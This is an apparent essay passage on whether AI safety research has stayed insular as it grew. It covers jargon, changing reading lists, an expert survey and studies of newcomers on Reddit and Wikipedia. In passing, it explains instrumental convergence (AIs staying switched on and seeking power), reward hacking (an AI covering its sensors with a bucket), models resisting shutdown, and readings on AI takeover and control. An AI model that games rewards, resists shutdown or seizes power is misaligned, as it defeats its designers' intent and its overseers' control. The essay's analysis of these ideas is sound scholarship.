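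AI models could also make a closed group more open. A researcher can ask a model for the best objections to a theory without knowing a critic or risking annoying a colleague. How people use the models may therefore matter more than how many people use them. Researchers who form a view first and then ask for objections stay more independent than those who start by asking what to think.

### Whether the field has opened as it grew

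Commenters on Transformer's article argued that its picture of a closed field was out of date. One wrote that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and that the UK AI Security Institute had held a conference to involve traditional academics and offered £15 million in grants, but could fund only half the projects it wanted to. The commenter also pointed to close collaboration between the *AI 2027* team, which published a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and proponents of "AI as normal technology", who expect much slower change. Another commenter said recruiters used to focus on effective altruists and LessWrong readers but now search much more widely, with BlueDot Impact advertising on LinkedIn.

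The commenters gave no sources for these claims, and conference papers are stronger evidence than sponsorships or advertisements. But the claims are specific, and they fit the rise in conference papers about safety. Another reader, who runs an AI safety program, agreed with Transformer that the community has a start-up mentality and spends too little time checking its assumptions. Both sides could be right, since researchers can meet more outsiders without opening their work to closer examination.

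A list of new contacts with outsiders also can't show that insularity has fallen, because insularity falls only if outside contacts grow faster than the field does. Suppose a field has 1,000 collaborations, 170 of them with outsiders. If the field doubles in size and newcomers behave exactly like existing members, both numbers double and the share with outsiders stays at 17%.

Growth has probably opened AI safety research to outside criticism unevenly. Governments and universities now employ people who work on AI safety, and some of them have publicly criticized its methods and been taken seriously. The field is therefore more open in whom it hires and reads than it was when most of its discussion took place on a few forums. There is much less sign of change in who funds and checks the research. A few related donors still support many of the organizations that train newcomers, and independent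 checks seem to be rare. In these respects, the field has probably grown but remained as insular as before.

Better evidence would not be hard to get, because Roytburg and Miller have published their data and code. Someone could calculate the share of collaborations within each community for every year since 2020. Including authors with only one paper would also show whether newcomers work with outsiders more often than established researchers do.

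## Shared jargon and required reading

In McLean's interviews, some of the experts who called AI safety insular complained that its jargon put outsiders off. But jargon also helps the field pass on its norms. A member who wants a fairer account of an opposing view can ask for it with one word, "steelman", and anyone who knows the word also knows that such requests are normal. Texts that everyone has read also save time, because people can take their main points for granted and move on to something new.

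### What three terms mean

A "crux" is a belief that, if you gave it up, would change your mind about something else. Suppose one person opposes a pause in AI development because she expects China to ignore it, while another supports a pause whatever China does, because he thinks nobody can control advanced AI. Evidence about China could change her mind but not his. If they ask each other for their cruxes, they learn which evidence is worth discussing. In ordinary English, however, the crux of a matter is its most important point, so someone who doesn't know the jargon may just repeat their best argument.

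MATS organized its winter 2023–24 strategy discussions around one crux a week, such as how hard alignment is. In one question, it asked fellows which beliefs they would have to give up before changing their minds about the best time to build human-level AI.

"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on and gaining power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The right-hand column adapts his comparison with money.

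| Claim about AI | Similar claim about people |
|---|---|
| Power would help AIs achieve many different goals | Money would help most people achieve their goals |
| Many AIs will probably seek power | Most people try to earn money |
| Many AIs will probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently | Most people would take over the world for money if they could |

Thorstad writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might find power useful but care too much about people to seize it. Several recent papers define instrumental convergence only as the claim that power is useful, although the argument for catastrophe needs the claim that an AI would seize it. Two people can therefore accept instrumental convergence and still disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

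Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for the third claim fail. Part of his evidence is that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused for sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable AI would do during a long task, but his distinctions are still useful. The term can also cover other claims, such as the claim that a rational agent would try to keep its current goals, which Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025).

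Outsiders are likely to hear the most dramatic version of the idea. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* introduces it as the accidental creation of "power-hungry AI systems". The article then explains the argument fairly, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". But someone who read only the headline would think the argument depended on machines being afraid.

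"Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In one of Thorstad's examples, an AI was supposed to minimize the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. An outsider may think the term refers to breaking into computers. In *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026), a LessWrong page where newcomers introduce themselves, a behavior analyst wrote that reward hacking looked a lot like "unintended reinforcement", a familiar problem in their work. Once they understood the term, they could suggest that their profession might have something to offer.

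Another newcomer on the same page announced a theory about "the non-guarantee of the validity of declaration at the third rank". A reader replied that they had no idea what this meant. The newcomer then described two people talking about green apples, one meaning a variety and the other unripe fruit, who discover the misunderstanding only because one happens to question the other's remark. LessWrong's jargon can cause the same problem. Readers tend to ask about an obviously technical phrase, but someone who knows the ordinary meanings of "crux" and "hacking" may not realize they need to ask.

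### How the canon has changed

LessWrong's canon, the texts its members are expected to have read, began with Yudkowsky's Sequences, which are mostly about reasoning in general. According to *Read The Sequences*, the collection has slightly fewer than 365 posts. LessWrong's *How can we think better on purpose?* acknowledges that the site can be "kind of intimidating" and suggests starting with 50 highlights, which take a day or two to read. The 2026 open thread still sends newcomers to them.

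Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wider audience to the argument that almost any final goal could give a very capable AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources, with disastrous results for people.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most things people can.) In his reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", Paul Christiano agreed that AI could well disempower humanity, but thought researchers could learn much more from experiments on weaker systems than Yudkowsky believed.

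MATS made Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" optional in its strategy course and advised anyone with time for only one reading to choose Christiano's response to it. Skipping "AGI Ruin" saves about 36 minutes, but those who do so know Yudkowsky's position mainly through a critic. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, from a follow-up course on the alignment problem, includes both in its main readings.

Most newcomers now meet these ideas in an introductory course. The best known, AGI Safety Fundamentals, grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England. New members often couldn't follow the discussion and stopped coming, while experienced members kept re-explaining basic concepts. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student, wrote a curriculum that people could work through first. By late 2021 a cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, and the course later became part of BlueDot Impact.

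*Technical AI Safety*, one of BlueDot Impact's current courses, is free and takes 30 hours. Groups of about eight have six two-hour meetings with an expert, so each newcomer takes up roughly an hour and a half of the expert's time. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

Such courses could let a community grow faster without diluting its culture. In the earlier example, each experienced member could bring one newcomer up to standard every two years, and the culture decayed if growth exceeded 50% a year. If reading replaced half of this teaching, each member could teach one newcomer a year, and the threshold would rise to 100%. But reading teaches concepts better than it changes habits. MATS expected its fellows to improve their strategic thinking mostly through repeated practice, ideally with feedback from a mentor or peers.

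The reading lists have also changed. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week course. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* comes from a fellowship for people working on AI strategy.

| Reading list | Place of older texts | Most of the main readings |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021–22 | Bostrom's argument from 2014 appears in the second week | Essays and technical papers |
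| MATS strategy groups, winter 2023–24 | Part of *Superintelligence* is required; "AGI Ruin" is optional | Essays on forecasts, alignment and policy |
| MIT AI Alignment, spring 2026 | Early papers on instrumental convergence are recommended | Videos, summaries and recent experiments |
| BlueDot Impact, current technical course | Older essays by Christiano and Holden Karnofsky are optional | Short explanations and recent findings |
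| Redwood Research, 2026 | No Sequences, *Superintelligence* or "AGI Ruin" | Forecasts, accounts of how AI might take over, and ways to control it |

Experiments on existing models have replaced much of the philosophy in course readings. Three of the four core readings in MIT's *Week 3* report experiments from 2024 and 2025. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* includes a text on whether models that resist shutdown are trying to preserve themselves or are confused by ambiguous instructions. Someone who learned the field from the Sequences and someone who took a course this year may therefore share a vocabulary but have read almost none of the same texts. One older text still assigned is Christiano's essay "What failure looks like", which is on the MATS, BlueDot and Redwood lists.

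### The case against jargon and a canon

An experienced scientist who doubts the field may not want to spend time on a long reading list. One commenter on *What standalone LessWrong posts would you recommend to most* valued LessWrong for providing "a common language for some complex ideas", but advised people to follow their curiosity over several years instead of reading everything at once. This advice is more suitable for someone who already enjoys the forum than for a statistician who wants to raise one objection.

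People can also use jargon to show that they belong to a group. In 2020 Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky compared the titles of about 64,000 dissertations and found more jargon in those from lower-status universities. In their experiments, people who felt lower in status also chose more jargon. Newcomers to AI safety may have the same incentive to use jargon, since they have the least status and the most to gain from sounding like members.

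Fluent jargon is poor evidence that someone has absorbed a community's norms, because newcomers can pick up the language much faster than the norms. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) reviews several studies in which newcomers' language moved toward that of their new community within their first few comments. Jargon doesn't reliably identify veterans either. *Social Meme-ing* (2023) tracked 3,174 users in 130 Reddit communities and found that people used more community-specific memes the longer they stayed. But the correlation was only 0.074, so time in the community explained about 0.5% of the variation.

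Courses may teach the field's conclusions along with its methods. MIT's *Week 4* sets students the goal of explaining why instrumental convergence is "central to concerns about advanced AI systems". Students could do that without accepting the idea, but judging by their titles, none of the week's 24 readings is a sustained criticism of it. A student could therefore meet the goal without learning how critics such as Thorstad would reply.

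Other course designers have tried harder to avoid this. In *Alignment 201 curriculum* (2022), Ngo warned readers not to assume a consensus about the usefulness of any research direction and encouraged them to form their own views. Redwood Research lists "The Case Against AI Control Research" alongside its own work on controlling AI. These lists still give most of their space to people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, which makes sense for a course on preventing catastrophe. This is a weakness only if students assume the lists reflect the balance of expert opinion.

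An old canon can also lock in how people think about a new technology. Many early texts imagined an AI that pursues a single goal without limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that language models became excellent reasoners largely by imitating people, without becoming maximizers of this kind. Readers of the early texts might look for the wrong dangers. But if recent work replaces those texts entirely, newcomers cannot see which of the field's earlier predictions failed.

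### How one word divided two research communities

Interpretability research shows what can happen when newcomers' reading starts too late. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". In the strict sense, the term means explaining how parts of a model cause its output. In a looser sense, it means any study of a model's internals. Some people use it for work by members of a particular community, whatever their methods, and others use it for all interpretability research.

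Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models. It distinguished the study of a model's internal circuits from a popular method that highlighted the pixels with the most influence on its answer. In 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models, which other researchers had been analyzing in similar ways since about 2016. Those researchers had held their own workshop since 2018. Many people who joined the community that formed around Olah's work came from outside machine learning because they worried about AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, and many researchers in the earlier community didn't know they existed.

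When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, some older researchers complained that they were presenting known methods as new. One joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small model that researchers train to read information from inside a larger one. A popular guide credited another technique, activation patching, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it in 2020. Some tutorials began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could do all the assigned reading and never hear of the earlier work.

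People who reinvent a method can also repeat old mistakes. Earlier researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random data than from a trained model. A newcomer unaware of this problem might report a meaningless result.

Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, and many of the complaints they cite are social media posts. They do not count how often newcomers reinvented something. They credit the new community with discoveries about how parts of a language model work together, and with making interpretability popular. By 2024 many older researchers had started calling their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders liked the term. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), however, reports that academics had still not widely adopted it.

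The episode complicates the hope that newcomers will bring new ideas. In March's model, recruits are useful because their beliefs differ from the organization's. Here, some of what seemed new to AI safety was already known in a neighboring field, where the people who could have supplied it used a different term for the topic in their papers.

### Jargon and who stays

Research on other communities suggests that jargon can discourage people from joining. In 2020 Tal August and colleagues analyzed more than 68 million posts and comments from 12 Reddit communities to study the language of r/science, where people discuss new research. Newer contributors used less specialized language than regulars. Contributors who later left had used less of it than those who stayed, even in their first comments.

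August and colleagues concluded that specialized language keeps some people out. The people who stayed may also have been more interested in science from the start, which would explain both their vocabulary and their persistence.

*Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape* (2017) compared many more Reddit communities. The gap between the language of newcomers and regulars was widest in stable communities with a distinctive vocabulary, such as one about cooking. General communities for pictures or world news had no distinctive language to learn. According to *Legends* (2020), which reviews this research, distinctive language also helps explain differences in how well communities retain users. The 2017 study found better retention where language was distinctive and changed quickly, so a community can be good at keeping members and still be hard to join.

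A 2020 experiment by Hillary Shulman and colleagues gives stronger evidence about cause. They asked 650 adults to read short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. People whose passages contained jargon found them harder to read and reported less interest in science. Letting them see a definition by moving the cursor over a word did not help. A glossary on LessWrong might therefore help newcomers less than rewriting the posts without jargon, although the forum's readers are probably more motivated than survey participants.

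### Whether unfamiliarity explains skepticism

People in AI safety sometimes suspect that skeptics just don't know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people with experience in AI. Only 111 responded, mostly academics.

| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or have only heard of it |
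|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at all. People in machine learning are also often unfamiliar with their own field's specialist terms. Over 40% of respondents had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" and "Markov random fields", or knew them only by name.

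People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate AI's catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. With so few respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4. Of those who knew the term well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 20 people knew the term well, so this gap amounts to two or three people.

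Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who already find the danger plausible may also be more willing to read about it, as in Trammell's account. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. If 35% of them and 15% of the other 700 learn what instrumental convergence means, and nobody changes their mind, then 210 people, or 21%, know the term. Half of them are worried, compared with about a quarter of everyone else, and the correlation between knowing the term and worrying is about 0.23. Field's result could therefore appear even if the literature persuaded no one.

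The survey partly tested whether skeptics merely need to hear the argument. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, including Russell's summary of the case for concern and a news article that did not mention AGI or threats to human survival. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. This is only weak evidence that hearing the argument isn't enough, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and each had only about 22 readers.

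The size of the groups' disagreement on each question is better evidence. If academics were skeptical mainly because they had never encountered the idea of instrumental convergence, they should have differed most from safety researchers on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. On a five-point scale, the gap on that question was only 0.36, compared with 1.70 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks and 1.64 on whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the survey also came from the fellowship that funded it.

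Overall, 51% of respondents expected these drives to emerge, although 63% knew little or nothing about the term for the idea. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% expected the drives while knowing little or nothing about the term. Outsiders can hold the idea without knowing the term, and Thorstad rejects the strongest form of the idea despite knowing the term very well. Unfamiliarity probably explains some skepticism, but Field's data give little reason to think it explains most of it.

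### When a shared vocabulary filters out disagreement

Required reading can select for agreement even if every text on the list is fair. Suppose learning about AI risk would be worth 100 hours of someone's time if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. Someone who thinks the danger is 50% likely should be willing to spend up to 50 hours, and someone who thinks it is 10% likely should be willing to spend up to ten. Only the first would take a 30-hour course, but both would read a two-hour summary. If people in the field only listen to objections from those who have taken the course, they will mostly hear from people who were already half convinced.

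Short introductions such as MIT's videos should therefore attract a wider range of opinion than the Sequences did, provided doubters can raise objections before doing the rest of the reading. Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI researchers in 2022, found that they preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical texts. Introductions that used their vocabulary would be easier to read for the people most likely to notice that a method already exists.

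Terms for ways of arguing, such as "steelman" and "crux", are the least likely to exclude critics. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can use them too, and they make it easier to challenge veterans. Terms for claims about AI are more likely to exclude critics. They help newcomers who can ask which claim a speaker means and then reject it, as Thorstad does, but they shut newcomers out when people treat rejecting a claim as proof of not having understood it.

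Nobody seems to have measured how strong this filter is in AI safety. Researchers could randomly assign machine learning specialists to read the same argument in LessWrong's vocabulary, their own field's vocabulary or plain English, then record who finished reading, who changed their mind and what objections each group raised. If the plain version drew more good objections, the jargon would be keeping out criticism the field needs.

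## Online communities that took in many newcomers at once

The story of Eternal September rests mostly on Usenet users' memories. Researchers have since measured what happened when Reddit forums, Wikipedia and other online communities grew quickly. Most of the forums they studied kept their character. Wikipedia's editors protected their articles, but the way they did it drove away people who could have helped.

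### Ten forums that Reddit promoted

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, each with its own subject, rules and volunteer moderators. For several years, the company automatically subscribed every new user to a short list of "default" subreddits, and a subreddit added to the list could grow enormously within months. NotTheOnion, a subreddit for true news stories that sound like satire, had about 240,000 subscribers when Reddit added it in May 2014 and over 3 million a year later.

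*Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 45.7 million comments from ten forums that Reddit added in 2013 or 2014. Reddit's administrators made the decision, so the growth came from outside the forums, which makes its effects easier to isolate. The table compares each forum with itself in the year before.

| Measure | Six months around the change | Following 12 months |
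|---|---|---|
| Average score of a comment (upvotes minus downvotes) | −0.35 | +0.30 |
| Share of comments with phrases such as "stupid post" | −0.11 percentage points | −0.10 percentage points |
| Difference from Reddit's usual topics | no clear change | no clear change |

Scores dipped and then rose above their old level, complaints became slightly less common, and the forums did not start to sound like the rest of Reddit. But as each forum grew, its members concentrated on a smaller share of the discussions. If this happened in a research community, more of newcomers' mistakes would go uncorrected and more of their good objections would go unanswered.

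Scores are an unreliable measure of quality here. A comment's score is a total, so it can rise just because more people read the comment. Scores also rose steadily on Facepalm, a forum that Reddit had not promoted, so part of the recovery may reflect a general trend. Lin and colleagues did not separate old members from new ones. If newcomers enjoyed the posts and outvoted unhappy veterans, the average would rise even if the veterans' complaint was justified.

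Reddit also chose which forums to promote, and probably favored popular ones with broad appeal, so the study provides little evidence about small, specialized communities. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of a forum about quitting bad jobs, cites other research in which surges disrupted small communities more than large ones.

### Why a surge may do only temporary damage

Lin and colleagues sketched a simple model of membership. If a forum has *M* active members, a fraction *p* of them leave each month and *c* newcomers arrive, the next month's membership is

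(1 − *p*)*M* + *c*.

If *c* people join each month and a fraction *p* of members leave, membership eventually settles at *c*/*p*, where arrivals equal departures. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, and each month 20% of them leave and 2,000 people join. Reddit then promotes the forum, and 20,000 people join every month afterward.

| Months after promotion | Active members | Share who joined that month |
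|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 28,000 | 71% |
| 3 | 53,900 | 37% |
| 6 | 76,400 | 26% |
| 12 | 93,800 | 21% |

Newcomers overwhelm the forum at first, but their share returns almost to normal within a year, even though people keep arriving at ten times the old rate. This might explain why scores dipped for only a few months. It also challenges the usual reading of Eternal September, because a community can keep taking in more newcomers without staying full of beginners.

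The first few months could still decide what kind of community the forum becomes. In the first month, 20,000 newcomers join the 8,000 remaining members. The forum can end up with 100,000 members who follow its norms if the regulars keep teaching, or just as many who follow different norms if the regulars give up and leave. The model treats all members as equally likely to leave, so it cannot show which will happen.

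AI safety has grown much more slowly than these forums. But good research judgment can take years to learn, while a forum's rules may take a few days, so a growth rate that would be modest for Reddit could still be too fast for a research field.

### How NoSleep kept its rules

One of the ten forums, NoSleep, publishes horror stories. Commenters must pretend the stories are true, and even "nice story" breaks the rule because it implies that somebody made the story up. The forum had about 240,000 subscribers when Reddit promoted it in May 2014. That number doubled in less than a month, and many of the new subscribers had never heard of the rule.

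Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 people connected with the forum, including moderators, writers and readers. The interviewees generally agreed that the forum had survived well. One said it had "gotten bigger but not necessarily worse".

The interviewees gave most of the credit to the moderators, who numbered about a dozen when the surge began and recruited more as the forum grew. They discussed difficult decisions and drafted announcements in a private forum, so newcomers got consistent answers. Ordinary members helped by voting down comments that broke the rules until Reddit hid them. The voting worked because regulars cared about the forum and agreed on what a good story was.

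Software made both jobs easier. A program called AutoModerator flagged obvious violations, and the comment box showed a reminder of the rules before anyone typed. Writers could submit only one story every 24 hours, which limited the damage an eager beginner could do. They could also correct and resubmit stories that broke the rules.

The stricter rules had drawbacks. Moderators tightened the requirement that stories be believable, which annoyed experienced writers who thought they could handle supernatural plots well. One writer said he now contributed less often. Some readers found the comments stilted, partly because the rules also banned criticism of the stories. That ban makes the low rate of complaints on NoSleep less reassuring.

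Kiene and colleagues found only one former member to interview, so they may have missed people who left because the forum got worse. Participation also grew less than subscriber numbers did. According to Lin and colleagues, the number of people commenting on NoSleep jumped when Reddit promoted it, but then grew by only about 8% over the following year, so most of the new subscribers apparently commented rarely or never.

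Forums often become stricter as they grow. In *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022), Reddit users explained that small forums can rely on votes and personal reprimands, while large ones need more rules. Strict rules are easiest to enforce when violations are easy to recognize. A program can search for a phrase like "nice story", but it would have much more trouble recognizing an unfair summary of an opponent's view.

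### Good newcomers whom Wikipedia turned away

Wikipedia's history shows how defenses against bad newcomers can repel good ones. The number of active editors on the English edition grew from hundreds in 2001 to a peak of 56,400 in March 2007, then began a long decline. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examined whether newcomers had become worse or Wikipedia had become less welcoming.

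Halfaker and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Five people rated the newcomers' first edits without knowing when the edits were made. They separated vandals and pranksters from people who were at least trying to help, whom the researchers called "desirable".

The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, so rapid growth brought in a larger share of troublemakers. The share then stayed about the same, but editors' treatment of desirable newcomers changed sharply over the following year.

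| Desirable newcomers | Early 2006 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit from their first session reversed | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

These percentages come from only about 80 people in each period, so the number who stayed fell from roughly 20 to nine. A single comparison this small could mislead, but the rate did not recover in later years. Desirable newcomers who had edits reversed were also less likely to stay than others who made a similar number of edits in their first session.

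Wikipedia's editors had good reasons to become stricter. Vandals were attacking articles, and a false biography of a living person had caused a scandal. Volunteers built programs that could reverse obvious vandalism in seconds, and others that let a person reject an edit with one click. These tools greatly reduced the work of protecting the encyclopedia.

The tools also gave editors fewer chances to teach newcomers. If someone who understood a subject put a fact in the wrong place, another editor might once have moved it. One-click tools only let editors accept or reject the edit. Wikipedia advised people whose edits were reversed to discuss the matter on the article's talk page. When newcomers did so, editors who had rejected their work by hand replied more than half the time, while users of Huggle, one of the fastest tools, replied only 7% of the time.

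Newcomers found it harder to change the rules as well. The community accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. In 2011, people proposed only 16. Newer editors were also more likely to have their changes to existing policies reversed. In March's terms, members still learned from the code, but recruits now had almost no influence on it.

However, rejected first edits probably explain only part of the loss. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reversed rose by 12 percentage points. Even if all of these additional newcomers left, and a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, as in 2006, the share who stayed would have fallen by only about three points. It fell by 14. Later rejections, deleted articles, warning messages and complicated rules could account for some of the rest. Newcomers may also have become less committed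 in ways that their first edits did not show.

### The same decline on other wikis

Wikipedia is unusual, and its decline might have had causes of its own, such as competition from Facebook and smartphones. Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) summarizes a study in which TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated most of the analysis on 769 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company whose sites mainly served fans of games, television shows and books. The results were very similar. The average wiki grew for a few years, leveled off and declined. As wikis aged, editors rejected more of newcomers' work, and fewer newcomers stayed.

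The wikis reached this stage in different calendar years, which makes a single outside cause such as Facebook less likely. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reported the same rise and decline across Wikipedia's language editions. Editions of very different sizes peaked at about the same age, which would be unlikely if editors had run out of things to write.

Wikia had too few automated tools for the study to measure their effect. Its wikis declined anyway, so such tools cannot be necessary for a decline, though they may have made Wikipedia's worse. The sample is also biased toward decline because it includes only wikis that became large, and communities chosen for having been large will often have shrunk since their peak. Fans may also lose interest when a television show ends, however well editors treat them.

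*The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025), a profile of Hill, describes what happened when a fan site made it harder to contribute. The project manager was proud of the changes, which stopped more than 70% of bad contributions. Hill's team then found that good contributions had also fallen by 20–40%, which nobody on the site had noticed.

Suppose the site had been getting 100 good and 100 bad contributions, and the new barrier stopped 70 of the bad ones and 30 of the good ones. The share of good contributions would rise from 50% to 70%. Someone who judged the barrier only by what got through would consider it a complete success, because they would not see the 30 good contributions it had stopped.

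The same problem could affect AI safety. If a forum or training program becomes stricter and the average post or fellow improves, its managers will notice the improvement but not the loss of, for example, a statistician who gave up after an abrupt rejection.

Communities can reduce the loss by helping newcomers before judging them. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes the Teahouse, where new Wikipedia editors can get support from experienced ones. In a later controlled experiment, Morgan and Halfaker found that newcomers invited to the Teahouse were more likely to keep editing. A community can therefore lose fewer people while keeping its standards, though experienced members have to spend time answering questions.

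### When the old members are out of step

Veterans may also feel that a community has declined because it has changed and they have not. In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied several million reviews from two beer-rating websites. They built a statistical model of each site's language for each month, then measured how much the language of each member's latest review differed from what everyone else was writing.

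New members first moved toward the site's current language. They later stopped adapting while the site's language continued to change, according to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015). This typically happened about a third of the way through a member's time there, whether that was one year or ten, according to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a linguist's summary of the study.

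The study covers words, which can change without making a review better or worse, though a person in that position could easily think that newcomers were ruining the site. An AI safety veteran who still gives probabilities after everyone else has stopped is out of step, but may be right to keep giving them.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *All Who Wander* (2015) found that people who took part in many communities kept adapting. Those who later left a community matched its language better than those who stayed, so sounding like a member is poor evidence of attachment. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) studied an Instagram community that promoted eating disorders. Committed newcomers changed that community's habits by leading a shift toward unusual spellings, while individual members returned to standard spelling over time.

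### Newer studies of newcomers' influence

*Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* compared the two directions of influence across 112 growing Reddit forums. In one model, people fully adopted a forum's language when they posted there. In another, they brought the language of forums they had used before, and a third combined the two. The researchers tested how well each model predicted the words of people whose comments they had not used to fit it.

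The combined model did best overall, but in six of the seven months it was at most about 2% better than the model of full adoption. Newcomers therefore seem to bring some habits with them but mostly write like the group they join. In a separate sample of nine forums, the combined model attributed about 85% of the words on three strict or specialized forums to the forum's own language, and 40% on three relaxed ones. Some of this difference is due to subject matter, since anyone who critiques photographs will use photography terms.

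The paper also cites a 2024 study by Atcheson and colleagues, which found that growing forums lost a little of their distinctive language. Neither newcomers nor long-standing members consistently caused the change. Dilution may therefore happen, but its effect on language seems small.

People drawn to a community by a burst of publicity may never become real members. *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (Attanasio, Corso and colleagues, 2025) examines 2.3 million posts from 2019 on r/conspiracy, Reddit's largest forum for conspiracy theories. Police arrested the financier Jeffrey Epstein that July, and he died in jail in August, which brought the forum to Reddit's homepage. People who first posted in the month after his death left sooner than those who had arrived between the arrest and the death, and their language stayed less like that of established members.

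This comparison is flawed because the data begin in January 2019, so the study counts anyone who had not posted since then as new. It finds about 3,900 newcomers a day after the arrest but only 3,100 a day after the death, which is odd if the death caused the larger surge. The newcomers counted after the arrest probably include more occasional users who had known the forum for years and would therefore write more like its regulars.

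If the result is right, the surge of interest in AI safety since September 2026 is somewhat less worrying, because many people drawn in by a news story may leave before they affect the field's habits. But r/conspiracy is not an example of good reasoning. A forum that loses casual visitors and keeps people who already sound like its regulars can preserve bad habits as effectively as good ones.

In June 2026, the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu launched a World Cup channel, and many users believed the company was trying to attract men. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026) analyzed 262 comments about this. Users who blamed the influx on the recommendation algorithm mostly suggested technical fixes, while those who blamed other people more often wanted to enforce or teach norms. Users also disagreed about whether sex should affect who belonged. The study did not measure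 how many men had joined or whether discussion had become worse, so it shows only how a perceived influx can start an argument about membership.

### What decided the outcomes

Active moderators probably helped more than any other factor. In Lin and colleagues' data, comment scores were about 0.6 points higher in months when a forum's moderators removed an unusually large share of comments, roughly a tenth or more. The higher scores don't prove that members wrote better comments, because removing a bad comment early also stops it from collecting downvotes. But NoSleep's members also said that active moderation helped, and moderators there also explained the rules to people who broke them.

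Strong moderation can also protect a mistaken group. Joseph describes how far-right nationalists took over the Croatian Wikipedia, filled its administrative positions and banned people who disagreed with them. Wikipedia's wider community took ten years to fix the problem. The nationalists had the same powers that make good moderators effective, so a community that relies on moderators also needs a way to replace them.

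Moderation software is cheap and fast, but its effect depends on what happens after it finds a problem. NoSleep's programs reminded people of the rules and let them try again, while Wikipedia's tools often rejected an edit on behalf of someone who would never reply to the person who made it. Both kept out unwanted material, but NoSleep's approach gave well-meaning beginners more chances to learn.

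A community can also grow by splitting. According to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), the average number of active users per Reddit forum stayed between about 3,100 and 4,100 from 2011 to 2020, although Reddit grew massively. People kept starting new forums, so the average one remained fairly small. AI safety could grow this way too, by forming smaller research groups, each with enough experienced members to teach its newcomers. The simulations by Fang and colleagues suggest that the groups would still need some contact with each other.

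### From hobby forums to a research field

None of these studies measured how well people reasoned. Votes show what readers liked, and readers may like a confident mistake more than a careful "probably not". Removals show what moderators disapproved of. Language shows whether people sound alike, but people who sound alike may have learned either to reason well or to agree. On NoSleep, a newcomer who asked whether a story was true broke the forum's most important rule, but on LessWrong the same question would be welcome.

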